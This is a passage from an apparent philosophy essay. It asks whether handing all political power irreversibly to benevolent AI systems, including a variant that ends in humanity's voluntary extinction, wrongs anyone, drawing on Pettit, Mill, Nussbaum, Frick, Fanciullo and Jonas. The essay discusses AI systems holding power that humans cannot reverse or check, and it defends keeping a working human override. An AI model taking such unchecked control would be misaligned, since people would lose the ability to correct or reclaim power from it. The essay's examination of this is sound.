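Niko Kolodny, whose 2023 book *The Pecking Order* offers a rival theory, thinks republicans worry about mere possibilities. As Pettit quotes him, their only grievance against a powerful man who behaves well is that "there is some counterfactual world in which he doesn't treat you well". Kolodny adds that this reasoning would make domination inescapable, since your neighbours would dominate you merely because they could overpower you if they all joined together.

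In reply, Pettit separates two kinds of possibility. It may be possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with you if it chooses, or it may be possible *that* an agent with such power will one day appear. A master already has power over his slave, even if he never uses it. Your neighbours have no such power as long as they are strangers with no plan and no reason to expect one another's support. Pettit contrasts them with the customers of a café who are all hostile to people of your race. These customers do dominate you when you walk in, provided each knows that the others would back him if he told you to leave.

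The distinction matters for the handover because thousands of separate AI systems hold the power. A system that schedules freight trains can't do much to anyone by itself. If the systems would support one another against a person who resisted them, they resemble the café. If they wouldn't, a person in variant A has a complaint only against systems that could upend his life on their own, such as the one that runs the courts.

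Pettit's reply shows that domination is something actual, but not how bad it is. He says that a person under another's power has two grounds for concern, the chance that the other will interfere and the power itself. The test case removes any chance of interference, so the power alone has to justify the complaint. Our horror at the kindly master may not show that power alone is enough. Pettit quotes Jake Zuehl's remark that the wrongness of slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined". Even a well-treated slave is another man's property and ranks below every free person he meets, and his master may die and leave him to a cruel heir. None of this applies to people in variant A, who are one another's equals and whose machines will never turn on them.

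Kolodny thinks the basic complaint is against being another person's inferior, and that only individual human beings can stand in that relation. He considers it a category mistake to rank a person below a collective body, and the same presumably applies to ranking a person below a machine. He would then have a serious objection to a world run by a few hundred owners, but none of this kind to variant A, where all humans are equally powerless. He allows that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable, but regards this as a less obvious complaint.

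In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) objects that Sparrow's reasoning would also apply to a perfectly good God, who could interfere with us whenever he chose and whom we couldn't remove. If a friendly AI is bad because it dominates us, we should also hope that God doesn't exist, which many admirers of Pettit's theory would find surprising. Luck concludes that we should want as much freedom as is compatible with a good agent being able to step in for the right reasons. He imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxuries. It would be better if a friendly AI could stop this, though humans would then be less free.

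This is a good reason to think other goods can outweigh non-domination, and most republicans would agree that non-domination is one good among several. It doesn't show that there is nothing bad about domination. Luck cites Anca Gheaus's view that parents have to dominate their children to some degree because children need care and intimacy. But Gheaus also wants parents to do so as little as they can, and legal rights against their parents improved children's lives. Children also grow up, and the people in variant A are already adults with sound judgement. Nobody in the test case needs machines to stop them from committing an atrocity.

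### Selling oneself into slavery

The first generation chose the handover, unlike people captured by slave traders. But even if they had knowingly voted for the whole result, and not just for each step, John Stuart Mill gives us a reason to doubt that their consent would settle the matter. Mill was very reluctant to overrule people's choices about their own lives. In *On Liberty*, he says that if a man wants to cross a bridge that may be dangerous, we should warn him and then let him decide. Yet Mill would not enforce a contract by which someone sells himself as a slave. We normally respect a person's choices for the sake of his liberty, but someone who sells himself gives up all his future liberty.

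Mill's argument against selling oneself into slavery rests on the permanence of the sale, so it applies even if the buyer is kind. He also doubted whether any agreement, except those about money, should leave people with no freedom at all to withdraw. This doesn't show that a ministry does wrong when it hands its planning decisions to an AI system, since it gives up only those decisions. A vote to hand over all power irreversibly is much closer to the slave contract.

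Robert Nozick disagreed with Mill and thought that a free society would allow people to sell themselves into slavery. But a person who does so gives up only his own freedom, and John Locke argued that a father's agreements cannot bind his children. People in the fourth generation never made any such agreement. They may sincerely say that they are happy with the arrangement, but their approval does not authorise it if refusing would change nothing.

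### Pilots, surgeons and the keys to the cupboard

People often rely on experts whose decisions they can't check. Airline passengers can't check the pilot's decisions during the flight, and patients under anaesthetic can't check the surgeon's. If this isn't domination, a defender of handing power to machines may ask why relying on machines that decide better than we do would be.

One answer is that we can withdraw our trust. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on twenty-four hours' notice. Bob can refuse her the keys tonight, but he does so on her instructions, and she can end the arrangement tomorrow. Similarly, a legislature can let a central bank set interest rates as it thinks best, within a mandate that the legislature can change.

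This answer needs some revision, because an anaesthetised patient can't withdraw her trust, yet the surgeon doesn't dominate her. The operation's limited purpose and short duration protect her, as do other people who can hold the surgeon to account if he abuses his position. Those people must understand surgery well enough to recognise malpractice. A right to withdraw is worth little if nobody has this kind of competence, or if nobody could survive exercising the right.

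Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, argues that a very large gap in ability would undermine these protections. Rost considers an AI system that has a limited mandate and that humans have a constitutional right to suspend or dissolve. A central bank may be opaque and still have to answer to legislators who can judge its results and replace its governors. If the overseers can no longer judge the results, they can't assess the bank's explanations or know when to dismiss anyone, so protections that normally work independently fail together. A formal power to override the system is then not enough. Republicans usually respond to domination by redesigning institutions, but Rost doubts that this can work when the power comes from the gap itself, and thinks the theory may need new foundations.

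That may be too pessimistic about variant A, whose people remain capable of judgement. They could notice that their rivers were dirty or that their friends were in prison without following the machines' reasoning. Suppose they had a switch that reliably returned all control to human institutions, that those institutions still worked, and that nobody ever wanted to press it. Daily life could be exactly as it is in variant A, with machines making every decision, but people would no longer live at the machines' mercy. The republican objection is therefore to a handover that people can't reverse, not to machines governing. Someone who values taking part in politics for its own sake will think this objection misses half of what is wrong. Those who think an unused switch makes no difference to anyone's life will side with Kolodny.

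### Control as part of a decent life

The capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which assesses people's lives by what they are able to do and be, supports a similar complaint even when there is no master. Nussbaum's list of central capabilities ends with control over one's environment, which has a political side (being able to take part effectively in the choices that govern one's life) and a material side (being able to hold property and seek work on equal terms with others). A person who can vote but stays at home still has the political capability, whereas nobody in variant A has it because no vote there is effective. Whether they have the material capability depends on what remains of property and employment once machines decide everything important about both.

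London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, use this approach to work out what AI systems must do to benefit people. They treat the basic minimum as a claim to function above a threshold in each of several distinct areas of life, and they deny that all aspects of a life can be measured on a single scale. If they are right, extra comfort can't make up for a shortfall in political control, and it was a mistake to ask whether influence is worth more than nine points of felt welfare.

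The capability approach avoids the dispute about agents, because the shortfall is the same whether an AI system, a cartel of owners or a market has taken control. But its threshold already includes a share in government, so it won't persuade someone who sees no loss in powerlessness. Political control is also harder to defend as a universal need than health or friendship, because millions of people today live contentedly without paying any attention to politics. Republicans at least argue that control matters because without it we have other goods only by permission.

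### Variants C and B

The people in variant C live under the same unchecked power as those in variant A, and a switch wouldn't help them, since they can no longer judge when to press it. If the machines vanished overnight, nobody would dominate these people any more, but they still couldn't run their own lives, so domination can't be all that has gone wrong. Pettit could call it interference if the machines had dulled their minds by deceiving them, but in the test case nobody deceives anyone. Nussbaum's list accounts for this loss better because it includes practical reason, the ability to form an idea of the good and plan one's life by it.

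Republicans, who object to domination, have no grounds for objecting to the ending in variant B. The last generation may object to the machines' power while they live, but they freely decide to have no children. That decision puts nobody under anyone's control, and after they die the machines have nobody left to dominate.

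## Whether humanity itself can be harmed or lost

Many of us would say that something terrible had happened to humanity in variant B, even though people there freely chose to have no children. We might mean that humanity is itself a victim, as a murdered person is, or that something of great value had disappeared, though this was a loss to no one in particular. Either way, we need to say what humanity is.

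### What has to survive

In the simplest sense, humanity is all living human beings, so it ends when the last member of *Homo sapiens* dies. In *‘Humanity’* (2024), Finneron-Burns tests this definition on three imagined cases in which human beings survive but humanity seems to have ended.

In Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but can't rebuild the population. A total utilitarian would think a few happy lives better than none, but Finneron-Burns doubts that this would reassure anyone who worries about extinction. She thinks humanity has ended in this case, though she admits that nobody can say how many people must remain for humanity to exist. If she is right, humanity in variant B ends some years before the last person dies, perhaps when only a few hundred very old people remain.

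In The Stupid Virus, an infection destroys everyone's ability to reason. People no longer use complex language, make art or discover anything. In another version, people lose their intelligence because they depend so heavily on technology. If humanity has ended in these cases, then humanity must consist partly of human abilities. The second version resembles variant C, where people can no longer judge or take responsibility. But it goes further, because people in variant C might still sing well and tell complicated jokes.

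In the Hell on Earth case, every human life is wretched, perhaps because of a climate catastrophe or a totalitarian world government. Finneron-Burns suspects that most people would say humanity had not survived. I find this the least convincing of the three cases, because prisoners in a labour camp are still part of humanity, however miserable they are. She recognises that humanity might instead continue without flourishing but lose its value. That seems a better description of Hell on Earth, and perhaps of The Stupid Virus too, since a person who loses the ability to reason is still a human being.

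In *On the survival of humanity*, Johann Frick describes a fourth case. Human beings exist in separate generations, each of which starts from scratch and has no idea that the previous one existed. The people could be as clever and happy as we are, yet Frick thinks that much of what we mean by "humanity" would be missing, because they lack a connection with one another across time. Scheffler, in a passage quoted by Crocker (2021), makes this connection part of survival itself. For humanity to survive, the human beings who exist at some future date must also descend from us in familiar ways and have successors of their own. If someone recreated human beings from stored DNA after a thousand empty years, the species would be back, but the chain of generations would have been broken. Wallace similarly thinks that the humanity people love is more than a biological species, because it has sustained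 cultural and personal meanings throughout its history.

Human continuity could therefore mean the survival of the species, its capacities or its connected history, and the variants affect these differently.

| What has to continue | Variant A | Variant B | Variant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The species | Continues | Ends | Continues |
| Human capacities | Continue | End, unless machines can have them | Partly wither |
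| A connected history | Continues | Ends | Continues, though people may understand little of it |

Someone who values only humanity's capacities may not think human beings are needed to preserve them. Conscious machines, or human minds copied onto computers, could reason, compose music and enjoy their lives. Nick Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and Toby Ord would extend the word to any new kinds of moral agent that we create. Under such definitions, humanity could continue without human beings.

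Finneron-Burns rejects that result. She defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, so it ends in all three of her cases, and also if machines replace us, however talented they are. She accepts that anyone who includes bodies in the definition has to explain why they matter. Drawing on Bernard Williams, she suggests that it may make no difference to the universe whether humans or robots do these things, but it matters to us because we feel kinship with our own kind.

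Mogensen thinks the right definition depends on why we care about human survival. If we want to conserve something valuable that already exists, we will count only beings that resemble us in mind and body. If we care about which values govern the future, we could accept descendants very unlike ourselves, as long as their values changed for good reasons. Under the second approach, it matters whether we could endorse each transition. This raises a problem for variant C, where people agreed to every step, but those who agreed to the last few were already losing the ability to judge them.

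Humanity survives in variant A on all of these accounts. A critic of comfort without influence therefore has to argue that humanity has lost something, perhaps control of its own history.

### Can a collective be a victim?

We often speak of harm to a company or a nation, and some groups do seem to have views of their own. Christian List and Philip Pettit, in their book *Group Agency* (2011), explain how this can happen without anything mysterious. Suppose a committee of three will promote a lecturer only if she is good at both teaching and research. One member thinks she is good at both, the second only at teaching, and the third only at research. Most members then think she is good at teaching, and most think she is good at research, but two of the three would refuse to promote her. To be consistent, the committee has to hold at least one view that most of its members reject. List and Pettit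 think a group counts as an agent if it can keep its judgements coherent in this way and act on them.

Humanity isn't such a group. Its eight billion people have no procedure for forming a common judgement and acting on it, and the United Nations is at most a distant approximation of one. Better institutions might one day make humanity an agent, and the handover would end that prospect. But being an agent isn't enough to make a group a victim. When a company's owners close it down and everyone involved finds better work, nobody thinks the company itself has been wronged. List and Pettit themselves hold that the rights and interests of individuals should determine which group agents exist.

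Genocide may be a better model, because it seems to be a crime against a people as well as against the individuals it kills. Card (2003), in *Genocide and Social Death*, argues that genocide differs from other mass murder because it inflicts social death, the loss of the relationships that give people an identity and make their lives meaningful. Things such as language, schooling, religion and kinship create these relationships within and across generations. Perpetrators can destroy the relationships by killing people or by destroying a culture.

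Social death could also happen gradually, since it has degrees and usually stages, according to a lecture in the PBS Wisconsin archive that uses Card's terms. It doesn't require a perpetrator, since Card allows that people can bring it on themselves by choosing isolation. In variant A, though, people keep their families, languages and festivals. They lose the real work of their political and economic institutions, which the lecture lists among the sources of social vitality, so they lose at most part of their social vitality. According to the lecture, a group's social death matters morally because its individual members suffer it. Card's account therefore identifies no victim beyond the people who lose these relationships.

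The philosopher Jonathan Lear studied the Crow of the western United States, a people that survived the end of its way of life. The New York Review of Books recounts that the Crow gave up hunting under pressure and moved to a reservation near the end of the nineteenth century. Many years later their chief, Plenty Coups, said that when the buffalo went away his people's hearts fell to the ground, and that "after this nothing happened."

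Lear thinks the remark means more than that people were sad. A Crow warrior could plant a stick in the ground during battle to mark a place he would not retreat from. There were no more battles on the reservation, so a man could still push a stick into the ground, but he could no longer do what the warrior had done. Something similar could happen to politics in variant A. Members of a parliament might still meet and raise their hands, but they would not be deciding how anyone lived.

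The Crow case differs from the test case in two important ways. The Crow changed their lives under pressure, whereas nobody in the test case coerces anyone. Plenty Coups had also known the old life and could say what had gone, while nobody in the fourth generation remembers running anything. Lear called his book *Radical Hope* because he thought Plenty Coups had hoped for a good future for the Crow that nobody could yet describe. The tribe still exists, and the University of Notre Dame's *Radical Hope Retrospective*, an interview with Lear, mentions his continuing friendship with its members. A defender of the handover could reasonably hope that the people in variant A would also find new ways to live well. That hope is harder to hold in variant C, because building a new way of life takes judgement.

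Individualists will say that these examples have only individual victims. Plenty Coups and the other Crow lost a world they loved, and on their view we can describe the whole wrong by describing what happened to these people. Theunissen, in *The Value of Humanity*, goes further and argues that whatever is good is good for someone, and that the value of people is no exception. Reyes Sáenz defends a similar position about animals, using the case of Australian authorities culling kangaroos to protect the earless dragon, a rare lizard. He accepts that species are useful and contribute to other valuable things, but denies that they have final value, so he thinks protecting a species can't justify violating the rights of individual kangaroos.

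I think the individualists are right that humanity isn't a victim. Feinberg denied that a species has interests of its own, and the same seems true of humanity. Inventing such interests would also be dangerous. Finneron-Burns notes that the good of humanity and the good of individuals can conflict, for instance if people could avoid extinction from climate change only by cutting their consumption so severely that they suffered. In variant B, if humanity had claims of its own, they might require people to have children they don't want.

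### Value without a victim

Something can be worth preserving without being a victim when it disappears. In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last man on Earth, who sets about destroying every living thing. To set aside animal suffering, suppose he only burns the last forest. Nobody will miss it, but many people think he acts wrongly. Reyes Sáenz rejects this kind of argument, and the intuition might be a reaction to the man's character. But if the forest is worth keeping for its own sake, an outcome can be objectionable even though it is worse for no one and wrongs no one.

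Frick thinks humanity has final value in this sense, like natural wonders, great works of art and cultures. He points to our capacities for language and rational thought, our sensitivity to moral reasons, our art and science, and our sense of history. The right response to something with final value includes wanting it to last. Frick allows that other considerations can defeat this reason to keep humanity going, as they would if future people's lives were not worth living.

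Frick's view differs from the idea that we should prevent extinction to create as many happy people as possible. That idea implies that it would be no worse for trillions of people to live all at once, followed by extinction, than for the same number to live over a much longer period, which Frick finds hard to accept. He says that cherishing something doesn't commit us to wanting more instances of it.

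Finneron-Burns objects that this reply confuses humanity with humans. There is only one humanity, so the question of creating more of it doesn't arise. There can be more humans, but if cherishing them gives us no reason to create more, we could cherish everyone alive and still let humanity die out. She compares humanity with a forest, which survives only if new trees replace the old ones. Frick could use the same comparison to answer that we may have a reason to plant trees because the forest is valuable, without having any reason to plant as many as the land will hold. He would then have to explain how many people humanity needs.

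Mogensen raises two further difficulties. The first is that Frick wants to stay neutral about adding happy people to the world, but Broome's work on neutrality suggests that such additions can cancel out the value of other goods. If so, the value of humanity's survival might not be enough to make a longer history better overall, because a longer history also contains more people. The second is that humanity may not deserve to be cherished in this way. Robert Nozick wrote in 1989 that after the Holocaust it would no longer be a special tragedy if humankind ended. Other species could also have grounds for complaint, since over the past 500 years mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians have been dying out at least as fast as species did in past mass extinctions. This is a reason to doubt that humanity's survival is good whatever humanity does. It counts less against variant A than against retained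 control, because people in variant A no longer decide what happens to other species.

Frick's view clearly counts against variant B, where everything he values about humanity ends unless machines can carry it on. It also supports an objection to variant C, where people have lost much of their sensitivity to moral reasons. It offers little against variant A, because people there have every capacity he lists, and he doesn't list self-government.

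### Loving humanity

Scheffler's thought experiments about the end of humanity concerned what the living would lose, but he has also asked why future generations should matter to us. Meijers and Wolters (2020), in *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?*, identify four kinds of reason in his book. We have an interest in future people because many of our projects depend on them. We love humanity. We value things, such as music and friendship, that would disappear with it. And we have a kind of reciprocal relationship with our successors, since they depend on us and the value of what we do depends partly on them.

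All four reasons depend on attachments that people already have, which limits their use against variant B. The first generation may love humanity and hope it lasts forever, but the fourth may love one another, enjoy their gardens and have no particular wish for successors. It would then be odd to tell the fourth generation that they have a reason to continue humanity because they love it.

Scheffler also recognises weaker reasons that come from the value of humanity itself and don't depend on attachment. They could favour extending the chain of generations indefinitely in conditions where people can flourish. These reasons would apply to the last generation in variant B even if its members felt nothing. But Scheffler denies that a thing's intrinsic value is by itself a reason to create more of it, so it is unclear how strongly these reasons could favour having children.

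Meijers and Wolters suspect that Scheffler relies on a ranking of outcomes that he claims not to need. If we have reason to keep humanity flourishing regardless of what we love, a world in which it flourishes seems better than one in which it doesn't. A critic of variant B can accept this, but must then face the usual puzzles about comparing populations.

In a review of the same book, Greaves argues that Scheffler's reasons are less distinctive than they look. Saying that we love humanity may only replace the question "why worry about future generations?" with "why love humanity?" If the answer is that future people's lives would be good, his account rests on the same facts as a broadly utilitarian one. The first point seems right, and it explains why an appeal to attachment gives so little reason for concern to people who lack that attachment. The comparison with utilitarianism seems too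 hasty. Someone who loves humanity might not care whether eight billion or sixteen billion people are alive in a given century, as long as they flourish, whereas a total utilitarian has to care a great deal. Wallace also argues that when we love humanity, we aren't directly concerned with the fate of individual future people.

Even if these reasons are genuine, they may not amount to a moral objection. Meijers and Wolters compare them with reasons to end poverty that come from our own attachments, which would be trivial next to the wrongness of poverty itself. In *Meaning and Value Across the Generations*, Scheffler (2025) treats such reasons as additional motivation that can work together with moral motives. Condemning variant B would still require a moral objection.

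### Projects that nobody finishes

Some people are troubled less by the future happiness that extinction would prevent than by the projects humanity would leave unfinished. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett said in 1978 that it would be a shame if humanity's story stopped soon, because it has been exciting and some of its long-term endeavours are incomplete. *Unfinished Business* (Knutzen 2023) develops this remark into a theory.

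The theory distinguishes the value of continuing something from the value of progressing towards a goal. We can value the continuation of art but not its completion, because art has no end point. Science aims at a systematic understanding of nature, and each generation can get closer to that goal. Knutzen compares the people involved to runners in a relay race that lasts several lifetimes. The early runners never see the finish, but they share in the victory if the team wins. The comparison avoids the problem with collective victims because it doesn't require us to treat the team as a being with its own interests.

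Knutzen also argues that this value is distinct from welfare. If people in the far future discovered how common intelligent life is in the universe, that would seem a meaningful achievement even if it made nobody happier. It also isn't obvious that we should always choose a long future with more total welfare over a shorter one in which humanity completes more of its great projects.

One might reply that achievements that benefit nobody are pointless. Knutzen considers a chain of people passing lights to one another, which forms a beautiful pattern visible only from space. If nobody will ever see it from there, there is no reason to make it. Science differs because the people taking part come to understand something, and understanding is worth having even when it isn't useful. This answer seems good enough for science, though it would be less convincing for a project whose point nobody involved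 could see.

In the test case, machines could finish the science, but whether that would achieve humanity's goal depends on what the goal was. If it was for human beings to discover how nature works, handing the work to machines could leave that goal unmet in all three variants, even though people in variant A could still do research for pleasure. If the goal was only for human beings to understand nature, machines that taught well might help people in variant A reach it sooner than they would have alone. People in variant C might not be able to follow the lessons, and in variant B there would eventually be nobody to teach.

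Knutzen accepts that, on this theory, nothing would be bad about humanity's extinction if humanity had completed its great projects or never begun any. Building just institutions is also part of humanity's business, but Knutzen doesn't think it gives us a reason to keep the species going, because justice only requires that institutions be fair if there are people. So an unfinished struggle for self-government is no reason for the people in variant B to have children. It could still be grounds for complaint in variant A, where people go on living and the struggle stops.

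Someone who values human achievement can even have reason to prefer that humanity end early. Mogensen discusses perfectionism, the view that excellence in art, science, politics or sport is good whether or not it makes anyone better off. Thomas Hurka, a leading perfectionist, thinks it more plausible to average such value than to add it up. Francis Ford Coppola's career might have been greater as a whole if he had stopped after *Apocalypse Now*, because his later films fell below the standard he had set. Suppose that three generations each score 80 for achievement and a fourth, living in comfort, scores 20. The average falls from 80 to 65, although the fourth generation achieved something. A perfectionist who averages could therefore prefer the peaceful ending in variant B to the long decline in variant C.

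Variant C raises another difficulty for perfectionists. Some define excellence as the full development of human nature. But if human nature changed, people without much judgement might be developing their nature as fully as anyone could. Mogensen mentions the Eloi in H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, our small, childlike descendants who have adapted to an easy life. It is hard to believe that we should have no regrets about them merely because they have fully developed their own nature.

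### How much would humanity's survival be worth?

If humanity has value beyond the welfare of individuals, we may sometimes have to weigh that value against their welfare. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues that there is no principled way to do this. The argument applies to Frick and Scheffler, and to Kaczmarek and Beard's view that extinction would waste our ancestors' sacrifices. Fanciullo compares four outcomes, which I rename here to avoid confusion with the variants.

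| Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|
| Extinction | People stop having children and the last generation lives out its life |
| Misery | Humanity continues indefinitely, and every life is miserable |
| Just Below | Humanity continues indefinitely, and every life is slightly too bad to be worth living |
| Just Above | Humanity continues indefinitely, and every life is barely worth living |

Extinction seems better than Misery, and Fanciullo expects people who believe in humanity's final value to agree. They should probably also prefer Extinction to Just Below, since they say humanity ought to flourish or at least have lives worth living. Nearly everyone would prefer Just Above to Extinction.

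We could turn Just Above into Just Below by making one life at a time slightly worse. At some point, humanity's survival would stop being better than extinction. If only welfare counts, that point comes when the good lives no longer outweigh the bad ones. If humanity's survival has extra value, the point should come later, but it is hard to say how much later.

We can see the problem by scoring each of 1,000 future lives as plus 1 or minus 1, and extinction as zero. The last two columns add a value for humanity's survival, first a tiny one (1) and then a large one (200).

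| Lives worth living | Lives not worth living | Welfare alone | With an extra 1 | With an extra 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,001 | 1,200 |
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 1 | 200 |
| 499 | 501 | −2 | −1 | 198 |
| 400 | 600 | −200 | −199 | 0 |
| 0 | 1,000 | −1,000 | −999 | −800 |

If the extra value is 1, it changes the comparison with extinction only when good and bad lives exactly balance. Humanity's supposedly great value would then matter less than whether a single life is good or bad. If the extra value is 200, humanity's survival is better than extinction as long as more than 400 lives are worth living. But nobody has given a reason to choose 200 instead of 150 or 300.

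A defender could say that the two kinds of value are too different for exact comparison. In an example Fanciullo takes from Parfit, it seems wrong to call either Einstein or Bach the greater genius, yet they aren't exactly equal, because one more good paper by Einstein wouldn't make him the greater. Perhaps humanity's survival and extinction are likewise roughly equal in value when slightly more than half of all lives are bad. But if extinction is definitely better than Just Below, rough equality must still stop at some point, and that point seems just as arbitrary.

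Fanciullo's argument is meant to make us suspicious of final value, given that a simpler view, on which only welfare counts, has an answer for every case. Fanciullo doesn't claim that the argument proves final value false, since there may be a correct weight that we have no way of discovering.

That simplicity is partly an illusion, because judging that a life is barely worth living requires deciding how many happy afternoons make up for a month of toothache, and there is no principled way to do that either. As in the sorites puzzles about heaps and baldness, we can also know that humanity's survival is worth some sacrifice but not every sacrifice without knowing exactly where the line falls. Similarly, we can know that a city should spend something on its cathedral without knowing the right sum.

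Another reply accepts a sharp boundary, so that humanity might have great value as long as people's lives are good overall, and none when they aren't. Fanciullo answers that the extra value would then almost never matter, because whenever lives are good overall, welfare alone favours survival. This is true if extinction brings no benefits. In variant B it does, because earlier generations have higher felt welfare than they would have had under retained control. Suppose retained control led to hard times, and a fifth generation scored only 10 for felt welfare. The total would be 262, which is less than the handover's 270, although every life in both histories is worth living. If humanity's survival were worth more than 8, retained control would be better overall. This sort of value could therefore matter a great deal, but it would still vanish suddenly when lives became slightly worse.

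Fanciullo's objection therefore weakens any attempt to derive a strict duty from the belief that variant B would be a great loss, though it doesn't refute the belief itself. Someone who can't say whether humanity's survival is worth more than one person's unhappiness has little basis for telling a whole generation that they must have children.

### What the total view leaves out

Fanciullo prefers the total view, which holds that only the sum of welfare matters. We can extend the test case by one generation, again counting only felt welfare and keeping generations equal in size. As before, welfare rises by five points per generation under the handover and by two under retained control.

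| History | Total after four generations | Fifth generation | Total after five generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handover, variants A and C | 270 | 80 | 350 |
| Retained control | 252 | 68 | 320 |
| Handover, variant B | 270 | nobody | 270 |

On the total view, variant A is better than retained control however long both continue, provided these trends last. Variant B is worse than retained control because it lacks the fifth generation, whose score puts retained control 50 points ahead. Any score above 18 for that generation would keep retained control ahead, so its members wouldn't need to be especially happy.

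This objection to extinction is strong, but the value it protects is replaceable. Suppose that people in variant B had larger families before they stopped having children, so that the fourth generation was two-thirds bigger. At the same number of points per person, that generation would contribute 125 points instead of 75, raising the total to 320. On the total view, a humanity that ended after four generations would then be as good as one that went on to a fifth. Frick and Scheffler would still see a loss, because having more people in one century doesn't extend the chain of generations. A larger last generation also wouldn't necessarily bring Knutzen's unfinished projects closer to completion.

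A total view that counts only felt welfare also ranks variants A and C equally, even though only the people in A could take responsibility for anything.

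## Hans Jonas's argument that there ought to be human beings

Hans Jonas (1903–1993) thought it would be wrong for people to let humanity end, even if nobody suffered and nobody had a right to be born. He studied under Martin Heidegger and later taught at the New School in New York. Chernilo (2017), in *Responsibility*, reports that Jonas considered his philosophy of living organisms his main achievement, but he is better known for *The Imperative of Responsibility* (German 1979, English 1984). German environmentalists adopted the book as a standard reference, though Theis (2019), in *Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung*, says they read it selectively. Theis considers its metaphysics, on which Jonas based everything else, both its most distinctive and its most problematic part.

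### Power that outgrew the old rules

In his lecture *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) starts from the ethics of earlier times. Rules such as "love thy neighbor" concern people who are alive together and can affect one another directly. People ploughed and fished without expecting to do nature any lasting damage, and nobody blamed them for remote consequences of well-meant acts. The effects of modern technology, however, spread across the world, can't be undone and add up, so each generation acts in circumstances that earlier ones have changed.

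Jonas worried more about the peaceful use of technology than about nuclear war. In a passage that Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux (2020) quote in *The Dialectical Dynamic of Life's Self-Preservation in Hans Jonas' Philosophical Biology*, he says that sane people can avoid a nuclear holocaust with relative ease, but that the peaceful use of technology is much harder to counter because everybody takes part in it and benefits from it.

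Earlier moral philosophers could take it for granted that there would be people. Jonas thought that once people had the power to end human existence, they needed a reason not to, and he argued that Kant's categorical imperative didn't supply one. Kant asked whether you could will the principle behind your action as a law for everyone. A lying promise fails this test, because if everybody made such promises nobody would believe them. But there is no contradiction in the idea that humanity ends, or that one generation sacrifices the next one's existence for its own happiness. The test determines which rules an existing community of rational beings could share, not whether such a community must go on existing. Kant also said that we should never treat people merely as means, but Jonas thought that this rule, too, covered only people who are alive at the same time.

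He therefore proposed a new imperative and worded it in four ways:

1. Act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life".
2. Act so that the effects are not "destructive of the future possibility of such life".
3. "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth."
4. When you choose now, "include the future wholeness of Man among the objects of your will".

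Jonas offers these as versions of a single principle, but the third requires only that people survive, in any condition, whereas the others require a life that is "genuine" or "whole". He meant the imperative for public policy more than for private conduct, since no individual's private choices could end humanity.

Jonas says that humanity ought to go on "regardless of the distribution of happiness or unhappiness", even if unhappiness persistently prevailed, so his principle is not utilitarian. A total utilitarian would say that such a history should end, and so would most people who thought about Fanciullo's case of endless misery.

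In 1972 Jonas could not justify the principle. He granted that someone could break it without self-contradiction, and near the end of the lecture he wrote, "here is where I get stuck, and where we all get stuck." In his view, people had gained enormous powers through modern science but had also come to see nature as empty of value, so they had no basis for rules about using those powers.

### The argument in six steps

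*The Imperative of Responsibility* was his attempt to supply the missing foundation. The book is long and difficult, but its main argument comes down to six steps:

1. Technology has extended the reach of human action so far that people could bring humanity to an end.
2. Kant's test of consistency, like other rules made for people who live at the same time, doesn't forbid this.
3. Living things have purposes of their own, and the capacity to have purposes is good in itself.
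4. What is good in itself ought to exist, and anyone who has power over such a thing when it is vulnerable ought to look after it.
5. Responsibility can exist only as long as there are beings capable of it, and human beings are the only ones we know.
6. The first thing that people are responsible for is therefore that there continue to be human beings.

The argument also depends on the premise that responsibility is worth keeping in the world. Jonas thought this followed from the goodness of having purposes. Other animals pursue the purposes they are born with, but human beings can choose their own and look after the purposes of others, so he regarded them as the highest form of something already good.

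### A duty owed to no future person

When one person has a duty to another, the other usually has a right to what is owed and could owe something in return. Jonas wanted a duty that depended on neither rights nor reciprocity, because someone who doesn't exist can't claim anything, including existence (Feinberg had reached the same conclusion about rights), and people in the distant future can do nothing for us.

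In a passage that Harper's Magazine's *Jonas on the Duty to Subsequent Generations* (2007) reproduces in German, Jonas accepts that later people, since they will exist in any case, will be entitled to accuse us if we carelessly spoil the world or the human constitution. He says they can hold only their parents responsible for the fact that they exist, but can hold remote ancestors responsible as well for the conditions in which they exist.

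If there are no people, nobody can make such complaints. Tiarsmith (2013), in *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, points out that if we had duties only to people who will exist, we would fail in our duty by leaving them a depleted world, but not by depleting it so badly that nobody could be born. Jonas avoids this absurdity by putting the duty to ensure that there are people ahead of any duty about how well they live.

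Jonas held that we have a duty to ensure that human beings continue to exist. Strictly speaking, he wrote, we are "not responsible to the future human individuals but to the idea of Man". He meant this idea to explain both why there should be human beings and what they should be like. As Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux explain, Jonas thought preserving our descendants' capacity to be truly human was more important than making them happy. He considered happiness too uncertain a concept to set the standard.

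Jonas is much less clear about what it means to be truly human. He also writes of the "authentic" human being, but Theis finds that such phrases give only a rough outline, and wonders whether Jonas had in mind the biblical belief that God made human beings in his own image. Toya (2021), in *Responsibility to Others in the Future*, offers a more definite reading, in which the idea of Man is the idea of a being capable of responsibility. This reading fits the last two steps of the argument and requires no religious belief.

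People can be responsible to a standard as well as to a creditor, so they may be able to owe something to an idea even though ideas, like Feinberg's Taj Mahal, have no interests. A judge is responsible to the law. If she ignores it to reach a settlement that happens to please both sides, she fails in that responsibility, and we can say so without claiming that she hurt the law. If Jonas meant something similar, letting humanity end could be wrong even if it wronged no one.

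Jonas therefore rejects the second of the three claims, that an outcome is morally objectionable only if it is worse for someone or wrongs someone. The non-identity problem doesn't affect his argument, which doesn't depend on who will exist. Frick also accepts that an outcome can be morally objectionable without a victim, but Jonas wanted to establish an unconditional duty, which takes a stronger argument than establishing a reason that other considerations can defeat.

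### From purposes to duties

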